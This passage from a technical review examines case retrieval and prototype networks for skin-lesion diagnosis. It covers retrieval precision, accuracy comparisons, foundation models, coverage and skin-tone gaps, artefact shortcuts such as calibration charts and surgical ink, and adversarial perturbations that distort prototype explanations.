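Gassner and colleagues measured retrieval precision separately for each class of HAM10000. They compared plain retrieval with a "saliency-enhanced" version, whose network also receives a map of the pixels that most affected a first classifier's prediction. Subtracting each precision figure from 100% gives the share of lesions for which the first image shown has the wrong diagnosis.

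| True diagnosis of the lesion | First case wrong, plain retrieval | First case wrong, enhanced retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 33% | 19% |
| Naevus | 5% | 5% |
| Benign keratosis | 20% | 18% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25% | 18% |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | 31% | 41% |
| Dermatofibroma | 45% | 0% |
| Vascular lesion | 0% | 7% |
| **Average of the classes** | **23%** | **16%** |

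For melanoma, enhanced retrieval raised the precision of the first image from 0.67 with plain retrieval to 0.81, so the share of wrong first images fell from about one in three to one in five. For actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, precision fell from 0.69 to 0.59. Gassner and colleagues suggest that the few examples of this class may have looked like solar lentigo or seborrhoeic keratosis. This confusion matters because those two are harmless, while Bowen's disease can become invasive. The figures for rare classes are unreliable because only a tenth of HAM10000 served as the test set. The perfect score for dermatofibroma, for example, comes from about a dozen images.

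Weighted by the number of images in each class, the first retrieved case would be from the wrong class for about 12% of HAM10000 lesions with plain retrieval and 10% with the enhanced version. These totals are better than the class averages because two-thirds of the archive are naevi, which are easy to match with other naevi. Precision also fell for cases lower on the list. On average, 49% of the six images nearest to a melanoma were melanomas with plain retrieval and 69% with the enhanced version, which Gassner and colleagues later showed to clinicians.

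All these percentages are calculated among lesions with the same true diagnosis, which the clinician doesn't know. The clinician needs the chance that a lesion is a melanoma when the first case shown is one. Suppose the first case shown is a melanoma for 81% of melanomas and 2% of naevi (the second figure is invented). Among the melanomas and naevi of HAM10000, 87% of the lesions for which a melanoma is shown first would be melanomas. In the screening population that Baldi and colleagues photographed, where one lesion in 218 was a melanoma, the figure would be about 16% if the 2% rate applied to all the other lesions.

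Newer retrieval methods have improved little on these results, at least on the 888-image set. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Composed Vision-Language Retrieval for Skin Cancer Case Search*, let the user add a text description of the lesion to the image. The first case retrieved had the right diagnosis 79.3% of the time, compared with 77.6% when they reran the method of Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues. That difference is smaller than the variation between their own test rounds. A system that always showed a naevus first would be right 64% of the time, because that is the share of naevi in the set. To write the text description, somebody must first identify the lesion's features, which inexperienced clinicians find hard.

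### Prototype networks against plain networks

A prototype network must base its answer on an image's similarity to a limited set of prototypes, which could lower its accuracy. Researchers usually compare networks by balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes. With eight classes, a program that labelled every image "naevus" would score 12.5%.

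Santiago and colleagues trained several designs on ISIC 2019, an archive of 25,331 images in eight classes, using five types of underlying network. ProtoPNet scored 1.4 to 27.1 points below the plain network in all five cases. Their own design, which combines whole-image and patch prototypes, matched the plain network or beat it by up to 2.6 points. They chose the settings and reported the results on the same validation images, so leads this small are weak evidence of better accuracy. In four of the five comparisons, patch prototypes alone scored about two points lower than whole-image prototypes alone. This fits the earlier concern that a patch can't show whether a lesion is symmetrical.

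ProtoPNet did better in a more recent comparison. In *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside PIP-Net, three plain networks and their own new design, CausalProto. They used two dermoscopic archives and PAD-UFES-20, a set of 2,298 smartphone photographs.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | HAM10000 | ISIC 2019 | PAD-UFES-20 |
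|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (plain) | 73.5 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| Best of the three plain networks | 75.0 | 70.8 | 61.5 |
| ProtoPNet | 71.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| PIP-Net | 74.5 | 71.2 | 60.0 |
| CausalProto | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |

PIP-Net was about as accurate as the plain networks, and ProtoPNet was about two points behind ResNet-50. Santiago and colleagues had found a 15-point gap between ProtoPNet and ResNet-50 on the same archive. The difference must come largely from how each group trained and tested the models, so a single published gap is weak evidence about prototype networks in general. A ProtoPNet described in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) classified only 70.4% of HAM10000 test images correctly. If the test images had the archive's usual mix of diagnoses, answering "naevus" every time would have scored about 67%.

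CausalProto has the best results here, but so far only its developers have reported them. It splits each image into two vectors, one meant for the disease and one for the surroundings, and training penalises any information the two share. To make a diagnosis, it combines the disease vector with each of 50 learned "surroundings" prototypes and averages the resulting probabilities. Because a small neural network does the combining, the diagnosis is no longer a plain weighted sum of similarities, which a clinician could check by removing one term, as in the worked example for ProtoPNet. CausalProto may therefore gain some of its accuracy by giving up the exact breakdown of each diagnosis that made prototype networks attractive.

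Correia and colleagues trained plain and prototype networks to separate melanomas from naevi in ISIC 2019 images, then tested them on images from elsewhere, using PH2 (a small set from a different hospital) and Derm7pt (a set of older images). The table gives the share of melanomas that the networks detected, averaged over the five underlying network types.

| Melanomas caught (%) | ISIC 2019 (904 melanomas) | PH2 (40 melanomas) | Derm7pt (252 melanomas) |
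|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 78.5 | 51.5 | 54.8 |
| Prototype network | 81.0 | 59.0 | 56.7 |
| Prototype network with mask loss | 80.3 | 61.0 | 55.6 |

Correia and colleagues conclude that their prototype networks generalise better than plain ones. The averages tend to support this, but individual results vary widely. With ResNet-50, the prototype network with mask loss caught 75.0% of the PH2 melanomas, compared with 32.5% for the plain network. With EfficientNet, the prototype version caught 50.0% and the plain one 72.5%. The fall from the first column to the other two is larger and more consistent than any difference between the rows. On Derm7pt, every kind of network missed more than 40% of melanomas on average but correctly classified at least 88% of naevi.

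### Foundation models

Most of the networks above were trained on tens of thousands of images or fewer. A foundation model is trained on a much larger and more varied collection, often without diagnoses, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called PanDerm, trained on over two million skin images from 11 institutions. PanDerm beat the next-best model tested by 4.7% on HAM10000 and 9.0% on PAD-UFES-20, and it was also the best at diagnosing melanoma on images from seven outside centres.

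Those results are for classification, and a model that classifies well may not be good at finding similar cases. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities in their own foundation model, DermINO, and nine existing ones. In the retrieval test, each model diagnosed an image by a majority vote of the image's nearest neighbours. On six sets covering a range of skin diseases, DermINO's AUC was 5.26% higher than that of the next-best model, MedImageInsight. PanDerm beat MedImageInsight at classification but did worse at retrieval.

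Xu and colleagues attribute this to training. MedImageInsight learned to match images with text, which groups images that share a medical description. PanDerm learned mainly to reconstruct hidden parts of images, which preserves fine visual detail. This explanation is plausible but untested. Either way, a hospital that wants to display similar cases should choose its model by retrieval results. Three of the six datasets in this comparison, however, came from the developers' own collections.

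### When the archive lacks the diagnosis

A classifier can only name diagnoses it was trained on. Retrieval is more flexible because adding new cases to the archive doesn't require retraining the network. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues tested this by giving lesions from the eight-class set to networks trained on only three classes. They scored the results by mean average precision, which is high when the lesions that truly have a diagnosis rank near the top for that diagnosis, averaged over all diagnoses.

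The first network scored 0.184 by its own output and 0.368 by retrieval from images of all eight classes. The second scored 0.198 and 0.403. When the same networks searched the three-class archives, they scored between 0.177 and 0.200, about the same as their own output, so the improvement depended on the archive covering all eight classes. A network trained on all eight classes reached 0.598, so the fuller archive made up for only part of the missing training.

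Adding cases helps only if the network's vectors separate the new diagnoses. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) trained a network on HAM10000 and ISIC 2019 and applied it to SCIN, a set of 6,517 images that mostly show conditions other than tumours, such as eczema and infections. Balanced accuracy was 0.62 on familiar lesions and 0.21 on SCIN's seven broad categories, where random guessing would give 0.14.

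They also looked at each image's ten nearest neighbours within its own dataset. On familiar lesions, about four more of the ten shared the image's diagnosis than random picks would have. On SCIN, the advantage was about half an image, even though the archive contained other images with the right diagnosis. Part of the drop is probably due to the new image type, since SCIN consists of ordinary photographs rather than dermoscopic images. DermLIP, a foundation model introduced in *Derm1M* (2025) and trained on skin images paired with text, did better on SCIN, with an advantage of about two images in ten.

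These results are compatible with the success of the three-class networks. Most of the classes those networks had never seen were other growths photographed through a dermatoscope, so features learned from melanomas and naevi still helped. Those features help much less in telling eczema from ringworm.

Rare diseases are harder to cover because few images of them exist. *SkinGPT-X* (2026) describes a collection of only 564 samples across eight rare skin conditions, gathered from medical libraries, clinics and treatment guidelines. The largest group, with 115 samples, was cutaneous neuroendocrine carcinoma (Merkel cell carcinoma), an aggressive cancer that is not among HAM10000's seven classes.

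HAM10000 has no category for Merkel cell carcinoma. If a clinician searches it with an image of one, the system will still return the nearest images as "similar", which means only that every other image in the archive is further away. The results might be four angiomas and two basal cell carcinomas, all correctly labelled. Because most of them are angiomas, which are benign, the display would suggest that an aggressive cancer was harmless.

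Developers could have the system show nothing when even the best match is poor, but they would have to find a suitable cutoff. In the study by Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues, the average cosine similarity was 0.667 between lesions with the same diagnosis and 0.601 between lesions with different ones. Those averages cover all the images, not just the nearest, so a useful cutoff may still exist. But they suggest the raw score would be hard for a clinician to interpret.

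Published accuracy figures mostly leave out lesions that the archive does not cover. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues dropped every diagnosis below a minimum number of examples, which was 150 in their largest set. The same kind of filter reduced Derm7pt from 1,011 images to the 888 that Wang and colleagues used, removing about one lesion in eight. Every lesion left in such a test has a possible match in the archive, which is not true of every lesion a patient might have.

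*MedPMC* (2026) describes a way to measure how well an archive covers a clinic's patients. Its developers took 10,524 skin photographs from hospitals in the Yale New Haven system and computed the distance from each photograph to the nearest image in each of several collections. A collection with a smaller median distance covers those hospitals' patients better. A clinic could do the same with its own photographs before buying a system. But the distances depend on the network that converts the images to vectors, and a near neighbour can still show a different disease.

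*Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology, warns that even the most visually similar case can mislead if its diagnosis has not been reliably confirmed. The warning applies to the many HAM10000 images without a pathology result.

### Darker skin

Kunwor and colleagues say that lighter skin dominates the large public archives. Researchers usually sort patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (skin that burns easily) to type VI (the darkest skin). The scale measures how skin responds to sunlight and is only a rough guide to colour.

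To separate the effect of skin tone from that of disease, Kunwor and colleagues tested four networks on DDI, a set of 656 images with comparable numbers from lighter, medium and darker skin. The networks classified lesions as malignant or benign. Each network's balanced accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between its best and worst skin-tone groups. The network trained on the cancer archives did worst on the lightest skin, while a general-purpose network did worst on the darkest.

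Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases were the larger problem in their tests. That seems right for these datasets, but it isn't evidence that skin tone doesn't matter. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, too few to settle the direction of the accuracy gap, and earlier analyses that they cite found lower accuracy on darker skin. Case comparisons also depend on the reference images. A patient with dark skin might get the right diagnosis but six reference images of light skin, on which the same disease can have a different colour. The clinician would then have a poor basis for judging the resemblance, even though a score based on matching labels would count all six images as correct.

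### Patients' own photographs

Most archive images come from clinics with trained staff and good equipment. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) mainly studied clinicians, but they also tested a network on photographs that patients had taken themselves. These came from an earlier trial in which 93 people at high risk sent in 1,521 photographs of 596 suspicious lesions. The network correctly diagnosed 53.9% of these images, compared with 76.2% of curated images.

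Some of the photographs were of poor quality. Others showed kinds of lesion missing from the training images, such as cancers without pigment and lesions on mucous membranes, so this fall is also partly a coverage problem. The network was still useful for the coarser task of flagging patients with skin cancer, with a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 59.2%. But the sample contained few cancers and no melanomas, so it can't show whether the network would catch a melanoma in a patient's photograph.

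Two photographs of the same case can lead to different answers. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026) reports tests of nine networks on cases with several images each. One selector knew the diagnosis and picked an image the network got right whenever there was one. It scored about 20 percentage points higher than a random choice. A clinic could not use this selector, because it needs the diagnosis in advance, and always choosing the best type of view gained only 2 to 8 points. Voting among the five nearest images showed the same pattern as an ordinary classifier. A clinician who is unsure about the retrieved cases could therefore take a second photograph and see whether the neighbours change.

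### What label counts leave out about clinicians

In an archive test, a neighbour counts as right or wrong by its label alone. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues expected clinicians to do better than a vote among the neighbours' labels, because a person can pick out the most fitting images and ignore the rest. They also expected users to notice when the retrieved cases looked nothing like the patient's lesion. Both expectations are reasonable, but the study did not test them because it had no users.

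Even if the retrieval figures are exactly right, the same precision could raise or lower a clinician's accuracy. Suppose a clinician recognises 85 of 100 melanomas unaided, and the first retrieved case is a melanoma for 81% of the lesions, both among those the clinician recognises and among those they miss. It would then be a melanoma for about 12 of the 15 missed lesions and something else for about 16 of the 85 recognised ones. A clinician who changed their mind only on those 12 would finish with 97 correct diagnoses, and one who did so only on those 16 would finish with 69.

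Archive tests also include only lesions that someone chose to photograph. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues cite an earlier clinical study in which an automated classifier missed melanomas because the user never photographed them.

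## Prototypes that show rulers, ink and coloured patches instead of disease

Clinical photographs often contain artefacts, things that are not part of the lesion, such as a ruler, hair, a pen mark or a dark corner. If an artefact appears mostly with one diagnosis, a network can use it as a clue, and a prototype network may learn a prototype that represents it. This spurious prototype raises accuracy on the archive, where the artefact and the diagnosis usually occur together, but causes errors in any clinic where they don't.

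### How common artefacts are

In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) outlined the artefacts they found in the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019. Dark corners or a dark circular frame appeared in 9,187 images (36%), ruler marks in 3,445 (14%) and ink, sometimes on the lesion itself, in 621 (2%).

An artefact is useful to a network only if it is more common with some diagnoses than with others. If a third of melanomas and a third of naevi had dark corners, the corners would not help the network distinguish between the two. Wegley and colleagues count the images that contain artefacts but don't break the counts down by diagnosis, so we can't tell from them how many of the artefacts could serve as shortcuts.

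Experiments that remove the lesion give more direct evidence. *CAMEO* (2026), which describes a method for training skin classifiers, cites work by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate on images with the lesion removed. They must have used what was left, which included rulers, ink, hair and the borders of the frame.

*CAMEO* also reports a recurring artefact in HAM10000, a bright ruler in the upper-right corner, which its heat maps consistently highlight. This is weaker evidence that the classifier relied on the ruler because, according to the paper, the heat-map method responds strongly to sharp edges. It might therefore highlight a ruler that hardly affects the diagnosis. Deleting the ruler and running the classifier again would show whether the diagnosis depends on it.

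### How a coloured patch becomes a prototype

The main example is the colour calibration chart, which appears in many ISIC photographs as coloured ellipses near the lesion. In the images Nauta and colleagues used for their medical study of PIP-Net, half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones did. The chart has no medical meaning, and presumably the clinics that used it contributed only benign lesions to this collection.

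The training set had 16,998 benign images and 2,192 malignant ones, so a network that always answered "benign" would be right 89% of the time. Almost half of the images contained a coloured patch, and all of these were benign, so a network could classify them correctly from the patch alone. The remaining images were roughly 8,500 benign ones and all the malignant ones. "Benign" is right for only about 80% of this group, which makes the absence of a patch mild evidence of cancer. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports that standard networks come to depend on the patch and lose accuracy on benign lesions photographed without one.

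Training does nothing to discourage a prototype network from using these artefacts as prototypes. ProtoPNet's penalties favour prototypes that match only one class. A coloured ellipse that occurs in thousands of benign images and no malignant ones meets that criterion better than a regular pigment network, which some melanomas also have. PIP-Net first learns prototypes by matching two altered copies of each image, without using the diagnoses. A large ellipse with a sharp edge is probably easy to recognise in both copies, so it can become a prototype at this stage. Later training with diagnoses then gives it a weight towards "benign".

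Suppose a clinic photographs the hypothetical patient's calf with a chart beside the lesion. The lesion's blue-grey edge matches a malignant prototype, which adds, say, 3.6 points to the malignant score. Three other prototypes match the chart, and each adds 2 points to the benign score, so the model wrongly diagnoses the lesion as benign by 6 points to 3.6. The screen would show one medically sound comparison with a melanoma and three comparisons between coloured ellipses.

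### The PIP-Net audit

Nauta and colleagues already knew about the coloured patches and had masks from earlier research showing where they were. They counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where the model detected it overlapped with a coloured patch. By this rule, 43 prototypes were patch-related, about a third of those the model used.

To test whether the model relied on coloured patches, they used malignant test images with patches pasted in. To measure accuracy without patches, they left out the images that had them and did not edit any. They then set the weights of all the patch-related prototypes to zero, without retraining the model, and repeated both tests. The table shows the percentage of images that each version of the model classified correctly.

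| Test images | Original PIP-Net | Patch-related prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a coloured patch | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Benign, without one | 95.6 | 93.8 |
| Malignant, as photographed | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, with a coloured patch pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |
| Full test set, without pasted images | 94.1 | 93.5 |

Pasting a coloured patch into images of malignant lesions cut the share that the model detected from 67.0% to 9.1%. The model's 94.1% accuracy on the full test set does not reveal this failure, because no malignant lesion in that set has a coloured patch. Leaving out the benign images with coloured patches lowered accuracy to 89.9%, which might have made a developer curious but would hardly have suggested a failure this large.

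Disabling the prototypes brought the figure for the pasted images back up to 65.7%. Since the test changes the image and checks the diagnosis, this is good evidence that the corrected model had largely stopped using the coloured patches and hadn't merely stopped showing them. A gap of 3.6 points remained between malignant lesions with and without a pasted patch, which may be because the remaining prototypes still responded to the patches a little or because the pasting covered some useful skin.

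The correction lowered accuracy on the full test set by 0.6 points. The corrected model caught about 8 more of the 361 malignant lesions and raised about 27 more false alarms among the 2,736 benign ones. That looks like a good trade in this test set, but it would look worse where cancer is rare. In the screening population that Baldi and colleagues photographed, one lesion in 218 was a melanoma. At that rate, the same shift on photographs without charts would mean about 170 extra false alarms for each extra cancer caught. This estimate is very rough because it rests on 8 lesions. The correction mainly helps with malignant lesions photographed with a chart, so its value depends on how often a clinic takes such photographs.

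Disabling the "patch-related" prototypes changed the results for malignant images, none of which contained coloured patches, and for benign images without patches. Some of these prototypes must therefore have been responding to something else. The 20% rule allows this, since a prototype could meet it even if four in five of its matches were to other things. A clinician might then have been shown ordinary skin as evidence that a lesion was benign, when much of the prototype's weight came from a calibration chart.

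The correction also changed what a clinician would see for benign lesions with a coloured patch. The original model found an average of 13.6 prototypes in each of these images, about 11 of them related to the patch. The corrected model found an average of 2.6 and still classified 99.9% of the images correctly.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* offers a possible reason: benign images with coloured patches are consistently at a smaller scale and may be easier to classify even without using the patch. But scale could itself be a shortcut. A network might learn that lesions photographed from further away are benign, and a prototype of this shortcut would look like normal skin.

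### Ink and scale bars

A coloured patch makes a network miss cancers, whereas ink makes it raise false alarms, probably because clinicians use ink to mark lesions that worry them. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images of 130 lesions (107 naevi and 23 melanomas). Violet surgical ink raised the network's melanoma scores and its false-alarm rate, and heat maps linked the false alarms to the markings. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned this association because ink was more common around melanomas in its training images. They advise against ink in any image that a network will analyse.

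Winkler, Sies and Fink found a similar effect when they superimposed scale bars on dermoscopic images. Four of the bars cut the network's specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network classified every benign lesion as malignant. Its sensitivity did not change significantly, so counting only missed melanomas would not have revealed the problem.

These networks had no prototypes, so the experiments show how artefacts affect a diagnosis, but not what a clinician would see in a case comparison. A prototype network trained on the same images could learn the same association between ink and melanoma. Its developers might find the mistake sooner, because a prototype of violet ink is easy to recognise. When ink causes a network to call a naevus melanoma, clinicians usually order a biopsy and the pathologist's report exposes the error, but they may never biopsy a melanoma that was called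 benign because of a coloured patch.

### Keeping prototypes on the lesion

Disabling a prototype works only if somebody has recognised it as spurious. Correia and colleagues used the lesion masks or hand-picked examples described earlier to try to prevent spurious prototypes from forming. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over their five types of underlying network.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | ISIC 2019 | PH2 | Derm7pt | Prototypes inside the lesion or on its border |
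|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | (no prototypes) |
| Prototype network, no supervision | 85.8 | 76.9 | 72.5 | Fewer than with chosen examples |
| With lesion masks | 86.3 | 79.7 | 73.9 | 100% |
| With chosen examples | 84.6 | 74.9 | 71.8 | At least 80% |

Training with lesion masks did not reduce accuracy on average, and it put every prototype where a dermatologist would expect it. Training with examples chosen by the user lowered accuracy by between 0.7 and 2.0 points compared with no supervision, and up to a fifth of the prototypes still fell outside the lesion. Correia and colleagues think the examples restricted the model too much by pulling its prototypes towards the user's choices. They also tried fewer settings with this method than with the others, which may account for part of the difference.

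Even with masks, the model may still use artefacts that its prototypes no longer show, because a match inside the lesion can depend on what lies outside it. Correia and colleagues did not add artefacts to images or remove them, so the only evidence is indirect. A model that relied less on the peculiarities of ISIC should do better on images from elsewhere, and masks did raise average balanced accuracy on both outside datasets, PH2 and Derm7pt. However, the effect differed between networks. With ResNet-50, masks raised balanced accuracy from 77.2% to 86.3% on PH2 and from 71.3% to 74.8% on Derm7pt. With EfficientNet, they lowered it from 78.7% to 75.0% on PH2 and from 78.6% to 73.4% on Derm7pt.

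The EfficientNet result is more awkward, because Correia and colleagues use that network to illustrate the benefit of masks. Without masks, its melanoma prototypes often lay near black edges and corners, and with masks they moved into the lesion. The two models were equally accurate on ISIC 2019, but the model with masks was less accurate on both outside sets, PH2 and Derm7pt. It should have been more accurate there if the other model had relied on the black edges. PH2 is small, so its results are noisy, but Derm7pt has about six times as many melanomas. A clinician would surely have preferred the explanations of the model with masks, even though it was less accurate on unfamiliar images.

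### Human feedback and equally good models

Correia and colleagues' use of chosen examples comes from a method called ProtoPDebug, in which a person inspects a trained network's prototypes and the network learns again from that feedback, for several rounds if necessary. Correia and colleagues left out the rounds and supplied their examples from the start, so their disappointing result is not a fair test of the full method on skin. The rounds could matter a good deal, because a network steered away from dark corners may start relying on rulers instead, and only a second inspection would reveal it. Users can also guide a classifier during training without this kind of prototype supervision. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model’s Decision* proposes a framework in which users observe the classifier's decision logic and correct it when it relies on confounding features.

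Repeated training is slow. Proto-RSet, the method introduced in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoids it by finding many versions of a prototype network that fit the training data almost equally well. When a user rejects a prototype, the program looks for a version that doesn't use it. The user can see the result quickly, and accuracy on the training data can fall only slightly.

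That last property is less reassuring when the training data contain a strong shortcut. A network that ignored the coloured patches might do worse on the ISIC training images, because it would give up a clue that is never wrong there. A rule that admits only versions with nearly the best fit could exclude that network and keep one that uses the patches through a different prototype. In the PIP-Net audit, the model that didn't rely on the patches happened to do only slightly worse, so this need not be a problem in practice, but fit to the ISIC images can't show whether it is.

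Both methods remove a prototype from the weighted sum, which eliminates its direct contribution. The artefact may still affect the diagnosis through the remaining prototypes, which share the same underlying network. Developers can test for this as Nauta and colleagues did, by pasting the artefact into images and comparing the diagnoses. Wegley and colleagues have made this easier for ISIC 2019 by publishing masks for ink, dark corners, rulers and hair.

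*CAMEO* corrects only the explanation. To deal with the ruler, it sets the heat map to zero in a zone that covers the top 30% and the right-hand 40% of the image. This is reasonable for its purpose, because it uses the map to build a lesion mask for preparing further training images, and the mask would otherwise include the ruler. But erasing part of the map doesn't change the classifier, so a clinician shown the edited map would not see any reliance on the ruler, and the map would also omit any part of the lesion that extended into that corner.

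### What a visible artefact is worth to a developer

Supporters of prototype networks can fairly call the PIP-Net audit a success for the method. The shortcut was visible as a set of prototypes, and setting a few weights to zero largely removed it. An ordinary network with the same shortcut would have needed new training data or a new training method, with a less certain outcome. Nauta and colleagues add that accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the problem.

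A sceptic could object that Nauta and colleagues already knew where to look. They chose the ISIC images because of the known coloured patches and identified the prototypes with ready-made masks. They reply that a person could also have sorted the prototypes by hand, since there were only 119.

Nauta and colleagues' work on hip X-rays supports their case. They found a shortcut there by looking through the prototypes, without a mask to guide them. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture, 20 responded only to one kind of view, which hospital staff take in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Such patients are more likely to have a broken hip. When Nauta and colleagues disabled these prototypes, the model gave zero scores to about half of the images with that view, so it had found no other evidence of a fracture in them. With skin lesions, the corrected model had enough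 other evidence to keep working. By disabling prototypes, a developer can learn whether a model has other evidence to use, which heat maps of single images would not have shown.

This kind of inspection finds artefacts that a person can recognise in a row of training images, such as a ruler or an ellipse. It can miss a prototype that represents differences in lighting, camera or distance to the skin, because that prototype may look like part of a naevus.

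### What it is worth at the bedside

A clinician sees the comparisons for one patient and can only accept or reject the answer, while a developer has time to examine every prototype beside many examples and can change the model.

A clinician who sees a coloured ellipse presented as evidence that a mole is benign should recognise that the reasoning is bad. It is less obvious what they should do next, because the diagnosis may still be right. In the PIP-Net test set, the original model correctly diagnosed every benign lesion with a coloured patch. A clinician whose patients resembled that test set would repeatedly see ellipses presented as evidence for correct diagnoses, and might reasonably conclude that the ellipses didn't matter. The failure would appear only with the first malignant lesion photographed beside a coloured patch, and by then the clinician would have learned to ignore the warning.

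A spurious prototype that looks like skin is worse than one that shows a ruler, because a clinician can't see from the image that it is spurious. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) say that people readily accept matches with such prototypes because of visual confirmation bias.

Image retrieval uses no prototypes, but it can mislead in the same way. Suppose the vectors come from a network that has learned to respond to calibration charts. Searching with the calf photograph, which includes a chart, would tend to return other photographs with charts, which in this archive all show benign lesions. The clinician would see six naevi, each with a confirmed diagnosis. Some would probably resemble the calf lesion by chance, because there are thousands to choose from. An attentive clinician might notice the charts, unless the images had been cropped to the lesion.

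### Actinic keratosis, where the background is a real sign

Actinic keratosis is an exception to the assumption that a prototype outside the lesion is a mistake. Long-term sun damage causes these growths, and the surrounding skin always shows it.

In their 2020 study, Tschandl and colleagues made heat maps for a classifier trained on HAM10000 and compared how strongly the maps lit up over the background and over the lesion. The background-to-lesion ratio was 0.48 when the classifier predicted actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease and 0.32 when it predicted anything else. They suspected that the classifier was picking up sun damage in the surrounding skin, and that people overlooked this clue because they concentrate on the lesion. An auditor looking for shortcuts might have flagged the higher ratio as a problem.

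They tested the idea on 189 fourth-year medical students with no training in skin cancer. After a half-hour introduction to dermoscopy, the students diagnosed 25 images, six of which showed actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease. The lecturer then told them to look for sun-damaged skin around the lesion, and they took the test again. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3% for actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, and from 55.2% to 59.1% overall.

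The study had no control group that repeated the test without the advice, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The students might also have started to answer "actinic keratosis" more often regardless of the image. The overall figures are some evidence against both explanations. The average student got about one more image right out of 25, and nearly all of that gain came from the six actinic images. Practice should also have improved scores on the other 19, and answering "actinic keratosis" more often should have lowered them, although the two effects could have cancelled out.

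The students' improvement doesn't prove that the classifier used sun damage, since a heat map shows where a classifier responds and not what it responds to. The improvement alone also doesn't prove that the clue is medically valid, because the 25 images came from a benchmark closely related to the training archive, and a clue that was only a quirk of those images would have helped the students too. Teaching them that a coloured ellipse means "benign" would also have raised their scores on ISIC images. We can accept sun damage as a sign because doctors know independently that sunlight causes the disease.

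A valid sign of disease can still mislead a network if it also indicates which clinic an image came from. Tschandl and colleagues describe the Queensland patients in their test images as typically fair-skinned with chronic sun damage, whereas the Vienna patients came from a centre for people at high risk of melanoma, and many had a large number of naevi. A network trained on an archive in which most of the actinic keratoses came from Queensland might therefore give sun damage too much weight and call a harmless growth on a Queensland patient's sun-damaged arm an actinic keratosis.

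The remedies could also remove useful evidence. A lesion mask would suppress sun damage along with rulers. This did not hurt Correia and colleagues' models, because they only separated melanomas from naevi, but the same method could harm a system that also diagnoses actinic keratosis. Their hand-picked examples excluded plain skin, and the same rule would exclude a prototype of sun-damaged skin.

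Clinicians could make the same mistake. A box on the skin next to the lesion looks like an error, so a clinician who has learned to distrust such boxes may reject a correct diagnosis of actinic keratosis. If a developer replaced the sun-damaged skin with healthy skin and the diagnosis changed, that would show that the network used the background, as the pasted ellipses did for PIP-Net, but someone with medical knowledge would still have to decide whether the network should use it.

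## Deliberate manipulation of prototypes

PIP-Net learned prototypes for coloured patches by accident, because its training images contained a shortcut. Someone with the right access could also mislead a prototype network on purpose, to get a wrong diagnosis or make the explanation meaningless. The evidence so far comes from laboratory experiments, many on digits, birds or ballots. How much these experiments matter for a skin clinic depends on what the attacker had to control and what a clinician would have seen.

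### Altering the image

Changing many pixels by amounts too small to notice can move an image's vector a long way. Someone with a copy of the network can calculate which changes have the most effect. Attackers usually pick changes that switch the label, but Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, looked for changes that kept the label and spoiled the explanation.

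They tested PrototypeDL, an early prototype network that compares whole images, on handwritten digits. In one example, the prototype nearest to an image of a 2 was also a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, that distance was 1.29 and the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94. The network still classified the image as a 2, so a user would have seen a correct answer with evidence for a different one. Across the test set, the altered images were about as close to prototypes of a wrong digit as to those of the right one.

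The final layer of PrototypeDL applies the same fixed weights to every image. Zheng and colleagues traced the problem to the earlier step that turns the image into a vector, so the final layer can correctly compute a weighted sum of wrong inputs.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, manipulated ProtoPNet in a similar way, using bird photographs. They changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, or about 3%, whereas Zheng and colleagues had allowed changes roughly ten times as large. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the stomach in the altered one. The similarity score was higher for the altered photograph, and the network still classified the species correctly.

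They then tried to move matches to arbitrary places in 200 correctly classified photographs. An attack counted as a success if it moved the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes. The attacks succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with one underlying network and 93.0% with another.

Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from altered images, reduced the attack's success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 20 percentage points, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. A clinic would probably not accept that loss to protect the explanations, especially when the attack still worked on more than a quarter of the images.

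If someone altered the calf photograph this way, the blue-grey prototype might match a patch of ordinary brown network. A dermatologist could notice the mismatch, but might assume the model had detected something subtle. Hoffmann and colleagues expect such flaws to be easy to spot in photographs of birds and harder in medical images.

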